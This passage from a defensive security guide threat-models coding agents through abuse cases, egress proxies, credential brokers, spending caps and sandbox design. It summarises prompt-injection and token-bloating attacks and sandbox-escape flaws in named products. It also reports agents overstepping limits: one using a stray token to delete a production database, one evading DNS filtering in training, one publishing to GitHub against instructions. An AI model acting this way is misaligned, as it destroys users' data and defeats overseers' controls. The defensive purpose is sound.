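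The agent had usually read the hostile file. In a closer comparison of two of the tasks, it warned the user in 30.9% of installations but only 8.2% of test runs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this difference to the agent treating installation files as something to check and test files as something to execute. A hostile test also doesn't need to change the model's behaviour in order to run.

The researchers also tried written security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The agent warned users more often, but thefts did not clearly decrease, in many cases because the warning came after the code had run. A rule in the instruction file may therefore help the security engineer notice an attack, but the company shouldn't count it as prevention.

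These percentages describe an agent without the other controls. Codex could use every tool without approval and could reach both the secret and the mock server. The results also depend on the product, and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best in a smaller comparison. Vendors have released stronger models since.

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested planted text in web pages, using a fake secret and tools that only recorded what the model tried to do. GPT-4o never complied when the text asked for the secret openly, but when the same request was presented as a routine technical requirement, the most effective wordings succeeded every time. GPT-4o is an old model, so its rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment shows how testing only crude attacks can make a model look safe. Rahman and Kim conclude that robustness came from limiting the destination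 or isolating the capability, and didn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

Neither experiment measures how often an agent encounters hostile text. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses that found about 15,300 prompt injections, or one in 78,000. Some were meant to protect content or identify bots. This rate suggests the risk from a random web page is low, but it doesn't measure the risk from an attacker who targets the invoicing company and posts in its bug tracker.

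### Secrets in files and environment variables

A developer's terminal may hold a cloud key in an environment variable, a named value that programs inherit from whatever started them. According to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox inherit these variables by default, including any credentials in them. The October version still states that sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to block, so a team has to name each file and variable it wants to block.

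A sandbox rule may also not cover every way of reading a file. In Claude Code, a sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox and follows the permission rules. The team needs to block the file in both the sandbox and permission rules, and should test both.

For AC-12, the invoicing company's harness starts the shell with an empty environment and adds only the variables the build needs. The shell can read the workspace and the installed compilers, but not the developer's home folder. Tests that call the payment service use a key that works only on the service's test system. Before each session, a secret scanner searches the workspace for live keys, because a careless insider may have pasted one into a test file. NVIDIA also recommends managing sandbox life cycles so that secrets and code don't build up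 inside them, and the company deletes each sandbox after the task.

Removing secrets before the agent starts doesn't necessarily protect them from packages installed during setup. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent begins work, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* says that setup scripts have full internet access. If a setup script installs a hostile package, the package may be able to read a secret and send it out before the model has read anything. A team can reduce this risk by keeping secrets out of the step that installs packages.

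*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* cites demonstrations in which researchers stole credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot by planting text in a pull request title or an issue comment. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which the repository looked clean. Inspecting a project before opening it therefore helps less than keeping anything worth stealing out of the sandbox.

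The best detective control here is a decoy credential, a key that looks real but grants no access and that no legitimate program uses. The company places one in the workspace's settings file, where a thief would expect to find the payment key. If anyone tries the decoy, the service that issued it alerts the security engineer. In both experiments, a planted secret likewise proved the leak by turning up elsewhere.

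If each session has a different decoy key, the engineer can identify which session leaked and check its log to see what the agent had read. The alert arrives only when somebody uses the key, which could be weeks after the theft. The proxy can also search outgoing requests for the decoy, which can detect a leak sooner but misses an encoded copy. Sometimes the agent itself will find the decoy and try it to make a test pass. Although this isn't theft, the engineer will still want to know that the agent uses credentials nobody gave it.

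### How an egress filter handles a request

Suppose a hostile package in the sandbox tries to send a file to an unknown server. The filter has four stages.

1. **Default denial.** The sandbox gives the shell no direct route to any network, only a connection to the egress proxy outside. In Claude Code on Linux, for example, each sandboxed command has a separate network space with no outside connection. Programs that ignore the proxy simply fail. Many database drivers do, so some harmless tools will need another arrangement.

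2. **Name resolution.** A connection needs a numerical address, and DNS is the system that finds the address for a name. The shell passes the name to the proxy, which checks it against the list of permitted sites and only then looks it up. Because the shell can't make lookups itself, it can't hide data in them. The proxy also refuses a public name that leads to a private address, since the request might otherwise reach an internal service that hands out credentials.

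3. **The decision.** The proxy compares the request with its rules. The simplest kind of rule checks only the name of the site. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, its rules can also cover the account, the repository and the method, which is the part of a web request that distinguishes reading from sending.

4. **The record.** The proxy records the time, session, site, address, rule, decision and number of bytes sent. If it decrypts the traffic, it adds the method and path. It sends each record to the security team's log server.

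The second stage is easy to get wrong because whoever controls a name can change its address between the check and the connection. Codex checks what address a name resolves to before allowing it, but OpenAI calls this check best-effort and recommends adding lower-level controls if hostile DNS is a concern. The proxy can avoid the problem by connecting to the same address it checked. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) covers OpenAI's September report of an agent that got past DNS filtering during a training run and reached a public chatbot.

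The record also omits programs' attempts to connect directly. The sandbox blocks these attempts, but only the host operating system's own log can show them.

### Private code sent through a permitted site

The simplest rule, allowing traffic by domain name, fails against AC-13 because outsiders use the same code host as the company. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a path for data to leave. A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic relies on the domain name the program gives it, and the program may be able to give an allowed name while reaching a different site. Even if the name is accurate, the program could send data to an outsider's account on the same site.

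The table compares a rule that permits the code host's name with the invoicing company's narrower rules, which only work because its proxy decrypts this traffic:

| Request to the code host | Name rule | Narrower rules |
|---|---|---|
| Push the date fix to the private repository | Allowed | Allowed, with the company's token |
| Push the source code to an outsider's repository | Allowed | Refused, because only one repository is on the list |
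| Comment in the public bug tracker with the outsider's token | Allowed | Refused. The proxy removes the token, and the company's own has no right to comment |
| Read a page in an outsider's repository, with private data in the address | Allowed | Refused, because reading has the same repository limit |
| Open a private pull request that names a customer | Allowed | Allowed, so a person has to notice it |

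Restricting HTTP methods isn't enough by itself to stop data from leaving the sandbox. Codex can limit its cloud agent to read methods such as GET, which blocks most uploads, but a GET request can still carry data in its URL. The restriction can also block legitimate requests. Git uses POST even to fetch code over HTTPS, so the proxy has to check the URL path to see which Git operation is being requested. Some APIs use a single path for every operation on every repository, so the proxy has to inspect the request body or block the API.

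Requests to the package registry can also carry data out of the sandbox. The company already limits the agent to packages and versions on the project's list. The proxy then replaces each request from the shell with a new one for the listed package, which contains none of the shell's text. A hostile program could still leak a little information through its choice of package, but an outsider would need access to the registry's records to read it.

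Traffic-volume alerts detect stolen code better than stolen keys. Suppose a normal session sends 20 kilobytes to the code host, and the whole source tree takes up 30 megabytes. An alert at one megabyte would detect someone copying the tree all at once. A thief who took 20 kilobytes per session would stay below the limit but need 1,500 sessions. A 40-character key would add only 0.2% to a normal session, too little for a volume alert to detect. The company therefore relies on decoys to detect key theft.

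Alerts on unexpected destinations have some experimental support. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, with hostile instructions in web pages. The agent contacted the attacker's address in about 88% of 480 runs, and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages. But the harmless pages gave it no reason to contact that address, so the second result doesn't show how many false alarms a real coding session would produce. The invoicing company can expect few, since its agent needs only two outside sites.

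### What vendors permit by default

Documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and E2B, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, described these defaults between May and October 2026:

| Product | Default network access | Gap to check |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's machine | None for commands | Turning on the network without the separate proxy feature gives unrestricted access |
| Codex cloud | Full during setup, none while the agent works | The ready-made list of about 70 domains includes github.com |
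| Claude Code | The sandbox is off. Once it is on, no site is permitted in advance and the developer approves new ones | The built-in web tools and local MCP servers run outside it |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | A firewall permits GitHub and a recommended list of sites | The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps |
| E2B | Full outbound access | The customer has to restrict it |

An MCP server outside the filter can bypass the narrow rules because it has its own network access and often its own token. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* lists a demonstrated leak of a private repository through GitHub's MCP server. A team should place such servers behind the same proxy and give them tokens as limited as the agent's.

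When Claude Code asks about a new site, the user can approve it for the rest of the session or permanently. NVIDIA considers a single approval that allows many uses inadequate, and wants a person to approve each exception. The invoicing company's developer would face many such prompts, so refusing every unlisted site is simpler. Claude Code has a setting that does this for sandboxed commands.

Someone also has to be responsible for the list of allowed sites. Since April 2026, organisations have been able to manage Copilot's firewall settings centrally, but by default the settings are still chosen separately for each repository, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). Lists tend to grow as developers run into blocked sites. The software company Docker warned in an August 2026 article, as reported by the Japanese technology site @IT, that blocking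 access by default with a long list of exceptions is closer to allowing it by default than it looks.

When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, a warning in the pull request shows the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. This is a useful detective control because reviewers see it where they already work. If the address or command contains secrets or private code, however, the warning could publish that data in a public repository even though the firewall blocked the request.

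### The credential broker

Some credentials can't simply be removed. The agent has to push the date fix, and the code host won't accept the push without a token. The credential broker lets the shell use the token without holding it:

1. The shell sends the push to the egress proxy without a credential.
2. The proxy removes any credential that a program has added, then checks the repository and the operation.
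3. If the rules permit the push, the proxy gives the broker the session number. The broker confirms that the session is open and supplies a short-lived token for that repository.
4. The proxy adds the token to the request's authorisation header and forwards the push.
5. The code host's answer goes back to the shell. The token does not.

If tokens are kept out of the sandbox, a hostile package can't find any there to copy. This also limits the damage from faults in the agent itself. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written summary of SiliconANGLE's reporting, describes a flaw in Codex that let someone with access to a repository extract GitHub tokens from the agent's container. OpenAI had fixed it by February 2026, partly by limiting what the tokens could do and how long they lasted.

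The package can still misuse the access while the session lasts. It can push a hostile branch or read any file in the repository that the token covers, because the proxy can't distinguish its requests from the agent's. @IT describes the same limit in Docker's sandboxes, where code can't copy an SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) but can use it while the sandbox runs. Borrowed access works only through the proxy, leaves a record there and ends with the session, so it is still much more limited than a copied key, which works from anywhere until somebody revokes it.

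Claude Code offers a form of brokering called masking. Sandboxed commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real credential when a request leaves for a permitted site. The feature depends on an experimental setting that decrypts traffic. The team should name the sites for each credential, because otherwise the proxy makes the swap for every permitted site. It is also worth checking where in a request any such broker can make the swap. If it can do so in the text of a message, an agent that quotes the placeholder in a public comment might publish the real key. The invoicing company's proxy adds credentials only to the authorisation header.

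The broker also helps detect a leaked production key. The broker and the payment service each log requests made with the key, and a script compares the two logs every hour. If the service's log shows a request that the broker never made, somebody has a copy of the key. This check works only if every legitimate program that uses the key goes through the broker.

Anyone who takes over the broker can use every secret it handles, so it has its own trust boundary.

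### Confidential facts in public commits

In AC-14, the confidential information that the agent leaks need not look like a secret. Suppose the company also publishes a small open-source library that customers use to fetch their invoices. The agent fixes the same date error there and, in the pull request, names the customer who reported it, or it adds a test based on that customer's real invoice. Describing a security flaw before customers can install the fix would be another such leak.

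An agent can leak information without an attacker. IT Brief New Zealand reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model that was supposed to report its results only in Slack followed a benchmark's public instructions and opened a pull request on GitHub. An egress rule can block that route, but the company does want to publish its library, so at some point a person has to judge the content.

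The company gives the agent a private copy of the library and no write access to the public one. A developer reviews the changed files, commit messages, branch name and proposed description. A separate release account then publishes the approved result as a single new commit. Using a single commit matters because Git keeps earlier versions of files. If the agent added a customer's invoice in one commit and deleted it in the next, publishing the whole branch would publish the invoice too.

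Secret scanning supports the reviewer by searching text for the formats that services use for their keys. A scanner can also compare strings with hashes of the company's known secrets. It prevents a leak if it runs before publication and blocks the release, but only detects one if it runs on the public repository afterwards. Scanners miss keys that somebody has split or encoded. They also miss confidential customer names unless the team supplies a list, and even then they would miss a description such as "our largest client in Oslo".

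When a scanner finds a live key in public, the owner should revoke the key before deleting the commit.

### Data that logs and providers keep

In AC-15, the data goes where the team intended, but it stays there too long or too many people can read it. The harness sends its assembled input, including every file the agent has read, directly to the model provider, so the egress proxy's rules for the shell don't apply.

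The input can pass through several systems. According to Microsoft, GitHub Copilot prompts first go through a GitHub proxy on Azure, which screens them before they reach the model. Microsoft advises organisations to disable the free version of Copilot because different policies apply to it. A developer who signs in with a personal account may therefore send the company's code under terms the company never accepted. The invoicing company puts the provider's address and account in the protected configuration, and its contract with the provider covers how long prompts are kept, who can read them and whether the provider may train on them. The company can't verify from outside that the provider follows most of these terms, so a residual risk remains.

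The simplest preventive control is to give the agent less data. It doesn't need customer records to repair a date function, so the company keeps production data out of the workspace and tests with invented invoices. The harness also replaces anything in a tool's output that looks like a key before adding the output to the model's input.

The company's own logs pose a harder choice, because investigators want a full record of what the agent read and did, but that record would also contain any secrets the agent came across. Masking only the user's prompts isn't enough. Codex's export of activity records is off by default and hides prompts unless somebody enables them, but according to OpenAI's documentation, the records of tool results include a snippet of the output. If a test prints a database password, the password could reach the log even with prompts hidden.

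The invoicing company can use the hashes in its log to prove what a text contained if the original still exists elsewhere. The harness masks secrets in both commands and output, and only the security team can read the log. The company deletes full outputs after 30 days but keeps the smaller records for a year. It accepts that this will make an attack harder to reconstruct if nobody notices it for two months.

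For detection, a script searches the log server every night for decoys and the formats of real keys. A match means masking has failed somewhere, and the key's owner replaces the key. The access logs for the log server and the provider's account show who has opened or exported stored sessions. If an employee who isn't involved in an investigation downloads 200 sessions, the security engineer should hear about it the same day.

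## Denial of service: exhausted resources and destroyed work

Kohnfelder and Garg define denial of service as making a system temporarily unavailable or unusable. Their examples include endless loops that take up the processor, large allocations of memory or disk space, crashes that force a restart, and unwanted use of "screen space, printer paper, and so forth". Coding agents can also exhaust reviewers' time and the budget for model calls. The word "temporarily" understates the worst case, in which an agent deletes work that nobody can restore.

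| Identifier | Abuse case | Preventive control | Detective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-16 | A loop uses up money, processor time or disk space | Limits on spending, time, processes, memory and disk | Spending alerts; progress checks |
| AC-17 | An agent deletes a repository, a database or a home directory | Credentials that can't delete production data; writes limited to the workspace | Alerts on deletions; restore tests for the backups |
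| AC-18 | A flood of issues or pull requests takes up the agents' or reviewers' time | Queue limits, with a separate queue for staff | Alerts on the length of the queue and its oldest item |
| AC-19 | A security check fails and blocks all work | Time and size limits for the check; failures confined to one session | Regular test requests with known answers |

All four records carry the letter D, although AC-17 could also be classed as tampering.

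### Loops that consume money

Model providers usually charge by the token, meaning a short piece of text, not an access credential. Because the harness sends the session record with every call, long sessions become expensive quickly. If each round adds 2,000 tokens to the record, the model reads about 2.6 million tokens in 50 rounds and 10.1 million in 100. Providers often charge less for text they have recently processed, but the total charge still grows.

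*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) lists some ordinary causes of runaway bills: an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls, repeated processing of large files, and a history that the software fails to shorten.

An attacker can also cause the extra work on purpose. In *SkillBloat*, Zheng and Chen (2026) rewrote 50 real skills so that Claude Code and Codex would perform unnecessary checks, reports and retries. They tried 20 rewrites of each skill and kept the most expensive run. On average, these runs used 5.42 to 10.15 times as many tokens as the original skill, depending on the agent and model. In one case, the cost of sorting the entries in a meditation log rose from $0.21 to $5.41 as the agent ran 28 commands instead of 3.

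These averages describe the worst of 20 attempts, and they overstate the effect on a company's bill. With GPT-5.5 in Codex, the average increase was sixfold, but the total cost of the 50 tasks rose only to about 3.5 times its normal level, from $133.34 to $464.31, probably because the largest multiples occurred on cheap tasks. The same caution applies to *Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which measured increases of up to 658 times using a malicious MCP server in a simulator. The normal run behind the 658-fold figure had produced just 87 tokens of output. The paper also found that other work on the same machine slowed by about half, which matters to a company that runs its own models.

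*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious skill in a real OpenClaw installation, where the cost of a request rose 2.75 to 14.79 times. In the case with the largest increase, the model read 218,697 tokens but wrote only 1,273, so a limit that counts only output would exclude most of the cost.

In most of these experiments the agent still finished its task, so a developer who looked only at the result would see nothing wrong.

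### Setting a spending limit

Suppose the invoicing company leaves 20 agents running overnight and all of them get stuck. If each spends $3 an hour for eight hours, the company loses 20 × $3 × 8 = $480. With a cap of $5 per task and one task per agent, each agent stops after 100 minutes and the company loses at most 20 × $5 = $100. If an unusually expensive loop raised spending to $15 an hour per agent, the company would lose $2,400 without the cap but still at most $100 with it.

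The cap has to survive a restart. If the harness treats a stopped task as a failure and starts it again with a fresh $5, the agents can keep running until morning and the loss returns to $480. The harness also has to check the budget before each call, because it learns the exact cost only afterwards. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe a way to do this:

1. A gateway outside the agent's control calculates the most that the next call could cost, from the length of the input and the maximum length of the answer.
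2. It reserves that amount from the task's budget, or refuses the call if too little is left. A task that has spent $4.90 of its $5 can't make a call that might cost $0.20.
3. After the call, it deducts the actual cost and releases the rest of the reservation.

If a subtask runs out of budget, it can continue only by drawing on a small reserve that all subtasks share and that is never refilled. This is a compromise between unlimited retries, which an attacker can exploit, and stopping at once, which can waste useful work. Of the interrupted subtasks that the system allowed to resume, 59% to 81% finished, depending on the type of attack.

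Chen and colleagues tested the system mainly on customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking, so the results may not carry over to coding. At the highest attack intensity, the system reduced token use by 76.9% when a tool returned huge outputs, by 22.5% when unwanted text accumulated in the session, and by 5.1% when tools kept reporting errors. However, the share of completed tasks fell from 57% to 43% in the attack that accumulated unwanted text. Without an attack, overall cost and success hardly changed.

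A tight cap also interrupts legitimate tasks. When Zheng and Chen limited each task to twice its normal output, token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times the normal amount, but the agents completed only 48% to 68% of the tasks. The invoicing company should set the cap well above the usual cost of a task and save the branch and session record when an agent reaches it. A developer can then review the work in the morning and decide whether to spend another $5 on it.

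The harness enforces this cap because calls to the model provider don't pass through the egress proxy. A monthly limit on the provider account is a useful backup, but with that limit alone, the team could lose its whole allowance in one night.

Spending limits don't restrict the programs an agent starts. A faulty test can launch copies of itself until the laptop stops responding, or write the same error message until the disk is full, leaving no space for the developer's other programs. The operating system should limit the sandbox's processes, memory and disk space, and end any command that runs longer than, say, 20 minutes.

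### Spotting a loop early

A spending alert compares a task's cost with that of similar tasks. If date fixes usually cost 60 cents, the harness can notify the developer when one reaches $2. Nobody may read the message at night, so the spending cap has to work without the alert.

Progress checks monitor what the agent is doing. A simple version raises an alert when the agent has run the same command five times, received the same output each time and changed no files. Chen and colleagues' gateway uses fixed rules of this kind, which take very little compute to run. But progress checks can wrongly flag an agent that is waiting for a slow build, and can miss one that makes a pointless edit in every round.

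A language model can judge less obvious cases. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) describes a controller that reads a coding agent's stream of events as the agent works. If the controller decides that the agent is stuck, it restarts the agent with new directions. If it decides the agent is stuck a second time, it ends the task. The controller's model calls cost money, so they should count towards the task's cap.

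### Deleted databases and home directories

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation management software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file.

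Crane had created that token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. One request deleted the volume in nine seconds, along with the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental businesses had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

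Crane published his account before he knew whether Railway could recover the data. Railway later recovered it, according to Abdelwahab on the company's blog. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API. Crane blames Railway and Cursor, and Abdelwahab writes for Railway, but they agree that the token was left on disk and that the deletion was immediate.

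When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This answer is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model generated it afterwards to answer his question. It is clearer that written rules against destructive commands existed and did not prevent the deletion.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* (2026) retells several similar cases from users' reports. In December 2025, a user asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and its deletion command also included the user's home directory. Another agent deleted about 15 years of family photos, which the owner recovered only because a cloud service kept deleted files for 30 days. Docker sells sandboxes and chose its examples accordingly, so the collection doesn't show how common such accidents are.

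An attacker can also aim to destroy work. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions with 13 harmful goals, including attacks on availability. The instructions achieved every goal on six coding-agent harnesses when the agents could act without restrictions.

The same preventive controls work whether the cause is an attack or an error. The invoicing company's shell can't reach the developer's home folder, and the proxy won't connect it to the production database. The agent's access token can push new branches, but the code host blocks it from deleting a repository or someone else's branch. The harness copies the workspace before each session because the latest edits may exist nowhere else. Approval prompts for destructive commands can also help, but they shouldn't be the only barrier.

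A delay like Railway's helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time, so the code host and the database service should alert the platform engineer to every request to delete a repository, branch or database, including requests they refuse.

### Is deletion tampering?

Deleting data also changes it, and Kohnfelder and Garg list formatting a hard disk under tampering. The choice of letter depends on what the company would lose at the step where the control acts. In AC-17, the control acts on the deletion of the invoice database, which would stop the whole service, so the case gets a D.

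Suppose instead that an agent deletes 40 of the company's 90,000 invoices. The service keeps running, but its totals are wrong. A control on deleting individual invoices protects integrity, so this abuse case would need its own record, marked T for tampering. It also needs different detection because missing invoices, unlike a missing database, may go unnoticed until somebody compares the totals with the bank's records.

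### Backups and restore tests

A backup is a corrective control in NIST's terms, because it reduces the harm after a deletion but doesn't prevent or detect the deletion. The abuse-case record has no field for corrective controls, so the company describes its backups under residual risk: "Up to 24 hours of invoices lost, and four hours without the service."

Those figures hold only if the backup survives whatever destroyed the original. The company keeps its backups with a different provider, under credentials that neither the agent nor the production service can use. It also keeps older copies, because if nobody notices the 40 missing invoices for ten days, every backup from those ten days will lack them.

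Once a month, the platform engineer restores the latest backup to an empty machine, compares the number and total value of the invoices with the figures recorded when the backup was made, and times the restoration. This restore test is a detective control for faulty backups, not deletions. The engineer should run it as if the entire production account were gone. At PocketOS, such a test would have shown that the recent backups depended on the volume they were meant to protect.

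### More work than people can review

Reviewers' time is the modern counterpart of Kohnfelder and Garg's printer paper. Suppose two developers can each spend two hours a day reviewing agents' pull requests, and each review takes 15 minutes. Together they can review 16 a day. If 20 agents each submit three a day, 60 arrive and 44 are left unreviewed. The developers can let the queue grow or read faster, which makes a harmful change more likely to get through.

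A queue limit prevents this. When 16 of the agents' pull requests are waiting, the harness starts no new tasks until someone reviews one. The agents could do more, but unreviewed code is of little use to the company and gets harder to merge as the main branch changes.

Outsiders can also flood the public issue tracker, although they can't start an agent session in the current deployment. If the company later lets an agent sort new issues automatically at 20 cents each, 2,000 fake reports would cost $400 and bury the genuine ones.

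Outsiders can easily get around a limit of five issues a day per account by using more accounts, so there also has to be a daily limit for all outsiders combined. Employees use a separate queue, which keeps a flood from delaying their work. The residual risk of AC-18 is that a customer with a real bug may still have to wait behind the fake reports. The company can detect a flood by tracking the length of each queue, the age of its oldest item and the share of issues from new accounts.

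### When a security check fails

Kohnfelder and Garg's definition also covers an "error mechanism that interferes with normal usage", and a security check can become one. For example, the script that compares pull requests with the session records might crash on an unusual file name. If the code host blocks all merges until the script finishes, one such file can hold up the whole team. An attacker who discovers the fault can trigger it deliberately. Checks that use a language model are also vulnerable to denial of service, and *From Shield to Target* (2026) studies such attacks.

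The obvious remedy is to let work continue when a check fails, but then anyone who can crash the check can also switch it off. The choice depends on whether the company could undo the harm that an unchecked action might cause, and on what it would lose by waiting:

| What fails | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The egress proxy | Block | Nobody can recall a leaked key, and a developer can fix the bug by hand |
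| The spending counter | Block new model calls | An unattended loop would have no limit |
| The secret scanner before a public release | Block | The release can wait |
| The log server | Continue for ten minutes while the harness stores the records, then block | Short faults are common, but a long gap would hide an attack |
| The second model that looks for misleading summaries | Permit, with a warning | It can only add warnings, and a developer still reviews the change |
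| The nightly comparison of signatures | Permit, and repeat it in the morning | It examines commits that are already merged |

Blocking is usually the better default for a coding agent because people can do its work in the meantime. It does more harm when the same check applies to people's changes, for instance when a failed test server holds up an urgent repair to the payment system. The company then allows two named developers to approve a single merge without the check, which runs as soon as it is working again. An attacker might cause a failure to get a change merged without the check, so every use of this exception alerts the security engineer.

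Good design makes the choice necessary less often. If the comparison script has a 60-second limit and a fixed amount of memory for each pull request, a file that crashes the script delays only the pull request that contains it.

To detect failures, a monitor sends each check two test requests every five minutes, one that it should allow and one that it should refuse. The second request is essential for checks that allow every request when they break, because developers soon complain about being blocked but have no reason to look for a fault when everything goes through.

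## Elevation of privilege: actions beyond the agent's authority

Most of the controls so far rely on the sandbox containing the agent and the harness applying its rules correctly. If either fails, the agent or a program it started can gain abilities nobody granted, and may then get around the controls against leaks, tampering and deletion too.

With a coding agent, authority comes from three places. The operating system permits an action if the account and the sandbox's limits allow it. The harness approves an action if a rule, an automatic reviewer or a person lets the call through. The user authorises an action by asking for it. The three often disagree:

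| Action during the date fix | Operating system permits it | Harness approves it | User asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the date function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete an old test that fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Search the developer's home folder for a missing setting | No | Yes, if a rule allows all searches | No |
| Restart a test database on the host, as the request says | No | No | Yes |

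The operating system's limits are the most dependable, but they don't reflect the task. The user's request describes the task but is written in ordinary language, which no program can fully check.

| Identifier | Authority exceeded | Abuse case | Preventive control | Detective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC-20 | Operating system | A trusted program on the host runs a file that the agent wrote | Host tools never open the workspace | Alert when a host process runs a file from a session |
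| AC-21 | Operating system | A fault in the sandbox lets a command write outside the workspace | A separate kernel and a disposable machine | Boundary tests; alerts on outside writes |
| AC-22 | Harness | An allowlist or automatic reviewer accepts a harmful command | Least privilege; approval of each exceptional action | Process monitoring |
| AC-23 | User | Untrusted text reaches a model as a user or system instruction | Origin labels that survive delegation | Comparison of claimed approvals with the developer's own messages |
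| AC-24 | User | The agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved | Narrow permissions and a way to give up | Alerts on repeated refusals, sent to someone who can stop the session |

All five records carry the letter E.

### A host program runs the agent's file

In AC-20, an attacker's program runs on the host without the agent breaking out of the sandbox. For example, a hostile test package could write an editor settings file into the working copy of the invoicing code. The sandbox allows this because the shell may write to the workspace. When the developer later opens the folder in an editor, the editor reads the settings and starts a helper program named in them. The helper runs on the host with the developer's full rights.

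Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe seven flaws that Pillar Security found in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity:

| Product | How the agent got past the limit | Vendor's response, according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | An editor extension ran a Python environment that the agent had changed | Fixed |
| Cursor | The editor's Git extension acted on Git settings in a folder the sandbox didn't recognise | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
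| Cursor | The program ran hooks from a configuration file in the workspace | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The host ran a task file that the agent had written | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Antigravity | The sandbox's list of prohibitions omitted some operating system features | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker, a program on the host that starts containers | Fixed |
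| Codex | The harness approved a Git command by its name alone | Fixed in version 0.95.0, with a bounty |

The first four rows are examples of AC-20. The Docker flaw is similar, except that the agent sends a request to a host program instead of leaving a file for it. An earlier Cursor flaw also fits AC-20, judging by the title of GCVE's *Cursor sandbox escape via Git hooks* (2026).

Google considered the Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because an attacker has to deceive the user or get them to trust a repository with planted instructions. That assessment may be reasonable for developers who open only their own company's code, but developers at the invoicing company also open customers' sample projects. Pillar sells a product that monitors files passing from agents to host programs, so it gains from presenting the problem as widespread. The vendors' fixes are better evidence that the individual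 flaws were real.

Project settings have long controlled how programs build, test and launch code, and their designers assumed that a colleague had written them. Write-protecting the harness's own configuration solves part of the problem, but every editor, extension and build tool has its own settings, so a list of forbidden file names will probably miss some.

The invoicing company therefore removes flow 12 from its diagram. The developer reviews the pushed branch on the code host's website and builds it in a fresh sandbox. Anyone who wants a full editor runs it inside the sandbox, with only the display on the host. A committed settings file could still reach the host when a developer next pulls the main branch, so the merge check requires approval for editor settings, tasks and hooks, as it does for build scripts.

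To detect AC-20, Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking whether each file came from the user, the repository or the agent. The harness can record every file that the shell writes, and a monitor on the host can report any program that runs one of those files. This works even for settings nobody knew were dangerous. It would be useless if developers still built the agent's code on the host, because every build would trigger a report.

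### A fault in the sandbox itself

AC-21 covers faults in the program that sets or enforces the sandbox's limits. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes two such faults that the security company Cato found in Cursor, both rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Cursor ran terminal commands in its sandbox without asking the developer, and let each command write to its working directory. The model could choose any directory for this, so planted text in a web page or an MCP response could lead it to make a sensitive folder writable. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548*, a command could then replace the helper program that enforced the sandbox, so that later commands ran without limits.

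The other fault involved symbolic links. Before writing through a link, Cursor tried to work out where it led. If this failed, Cursor used the location of the link itself, which was inside the workspace, and allowed the write.

In both cases, an attacker could influence the information the sandbox used to set its limits. A safer harness sets the writable folder once, when the session starts, and ignores any other value from the model. It refuses any write whose destination it can't determine.

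Cato reported the faults on 19 February 2026. Cursor rejected the reports four days later because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers. Cato appealed to Cursor's security team, which reopened the case, and version 3.0 fixed both faults on 2 April.

Antigravity's incomplete list of prohibited operations also allowed elevation of privilege. The sandbox permitted anything not on the list, so its designers had to anticipate every dangerous operation. Denying operations by default, as the egress proxy does, avoids this problem but sometimes blocks harmless work.

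The invoicing company installs the sandbox program under an administrator's account, so neither the agent nor the developer's ordinary account can replace it. After every update, a script inside the sandbox tries to write a harmless marker file to several locations outside it. Some attempts go through a symbolic link or start from an unusual working directory. Every attempt must fail and trigger an alert. The alerts come from the host operating system's records, because a faulty sandbox may log a forbidden write as a permitted one.

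### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

All programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory, devices and network connections. Programs send requests to the kernel through system calls. Sandboxing technologies differ mainly in whether the agent's programs make these calls to the host's own kernel.

| Technology | What it shares with the host | What the agent's programs have of their own | What an attacker can exploit |
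|---|---|---|---|
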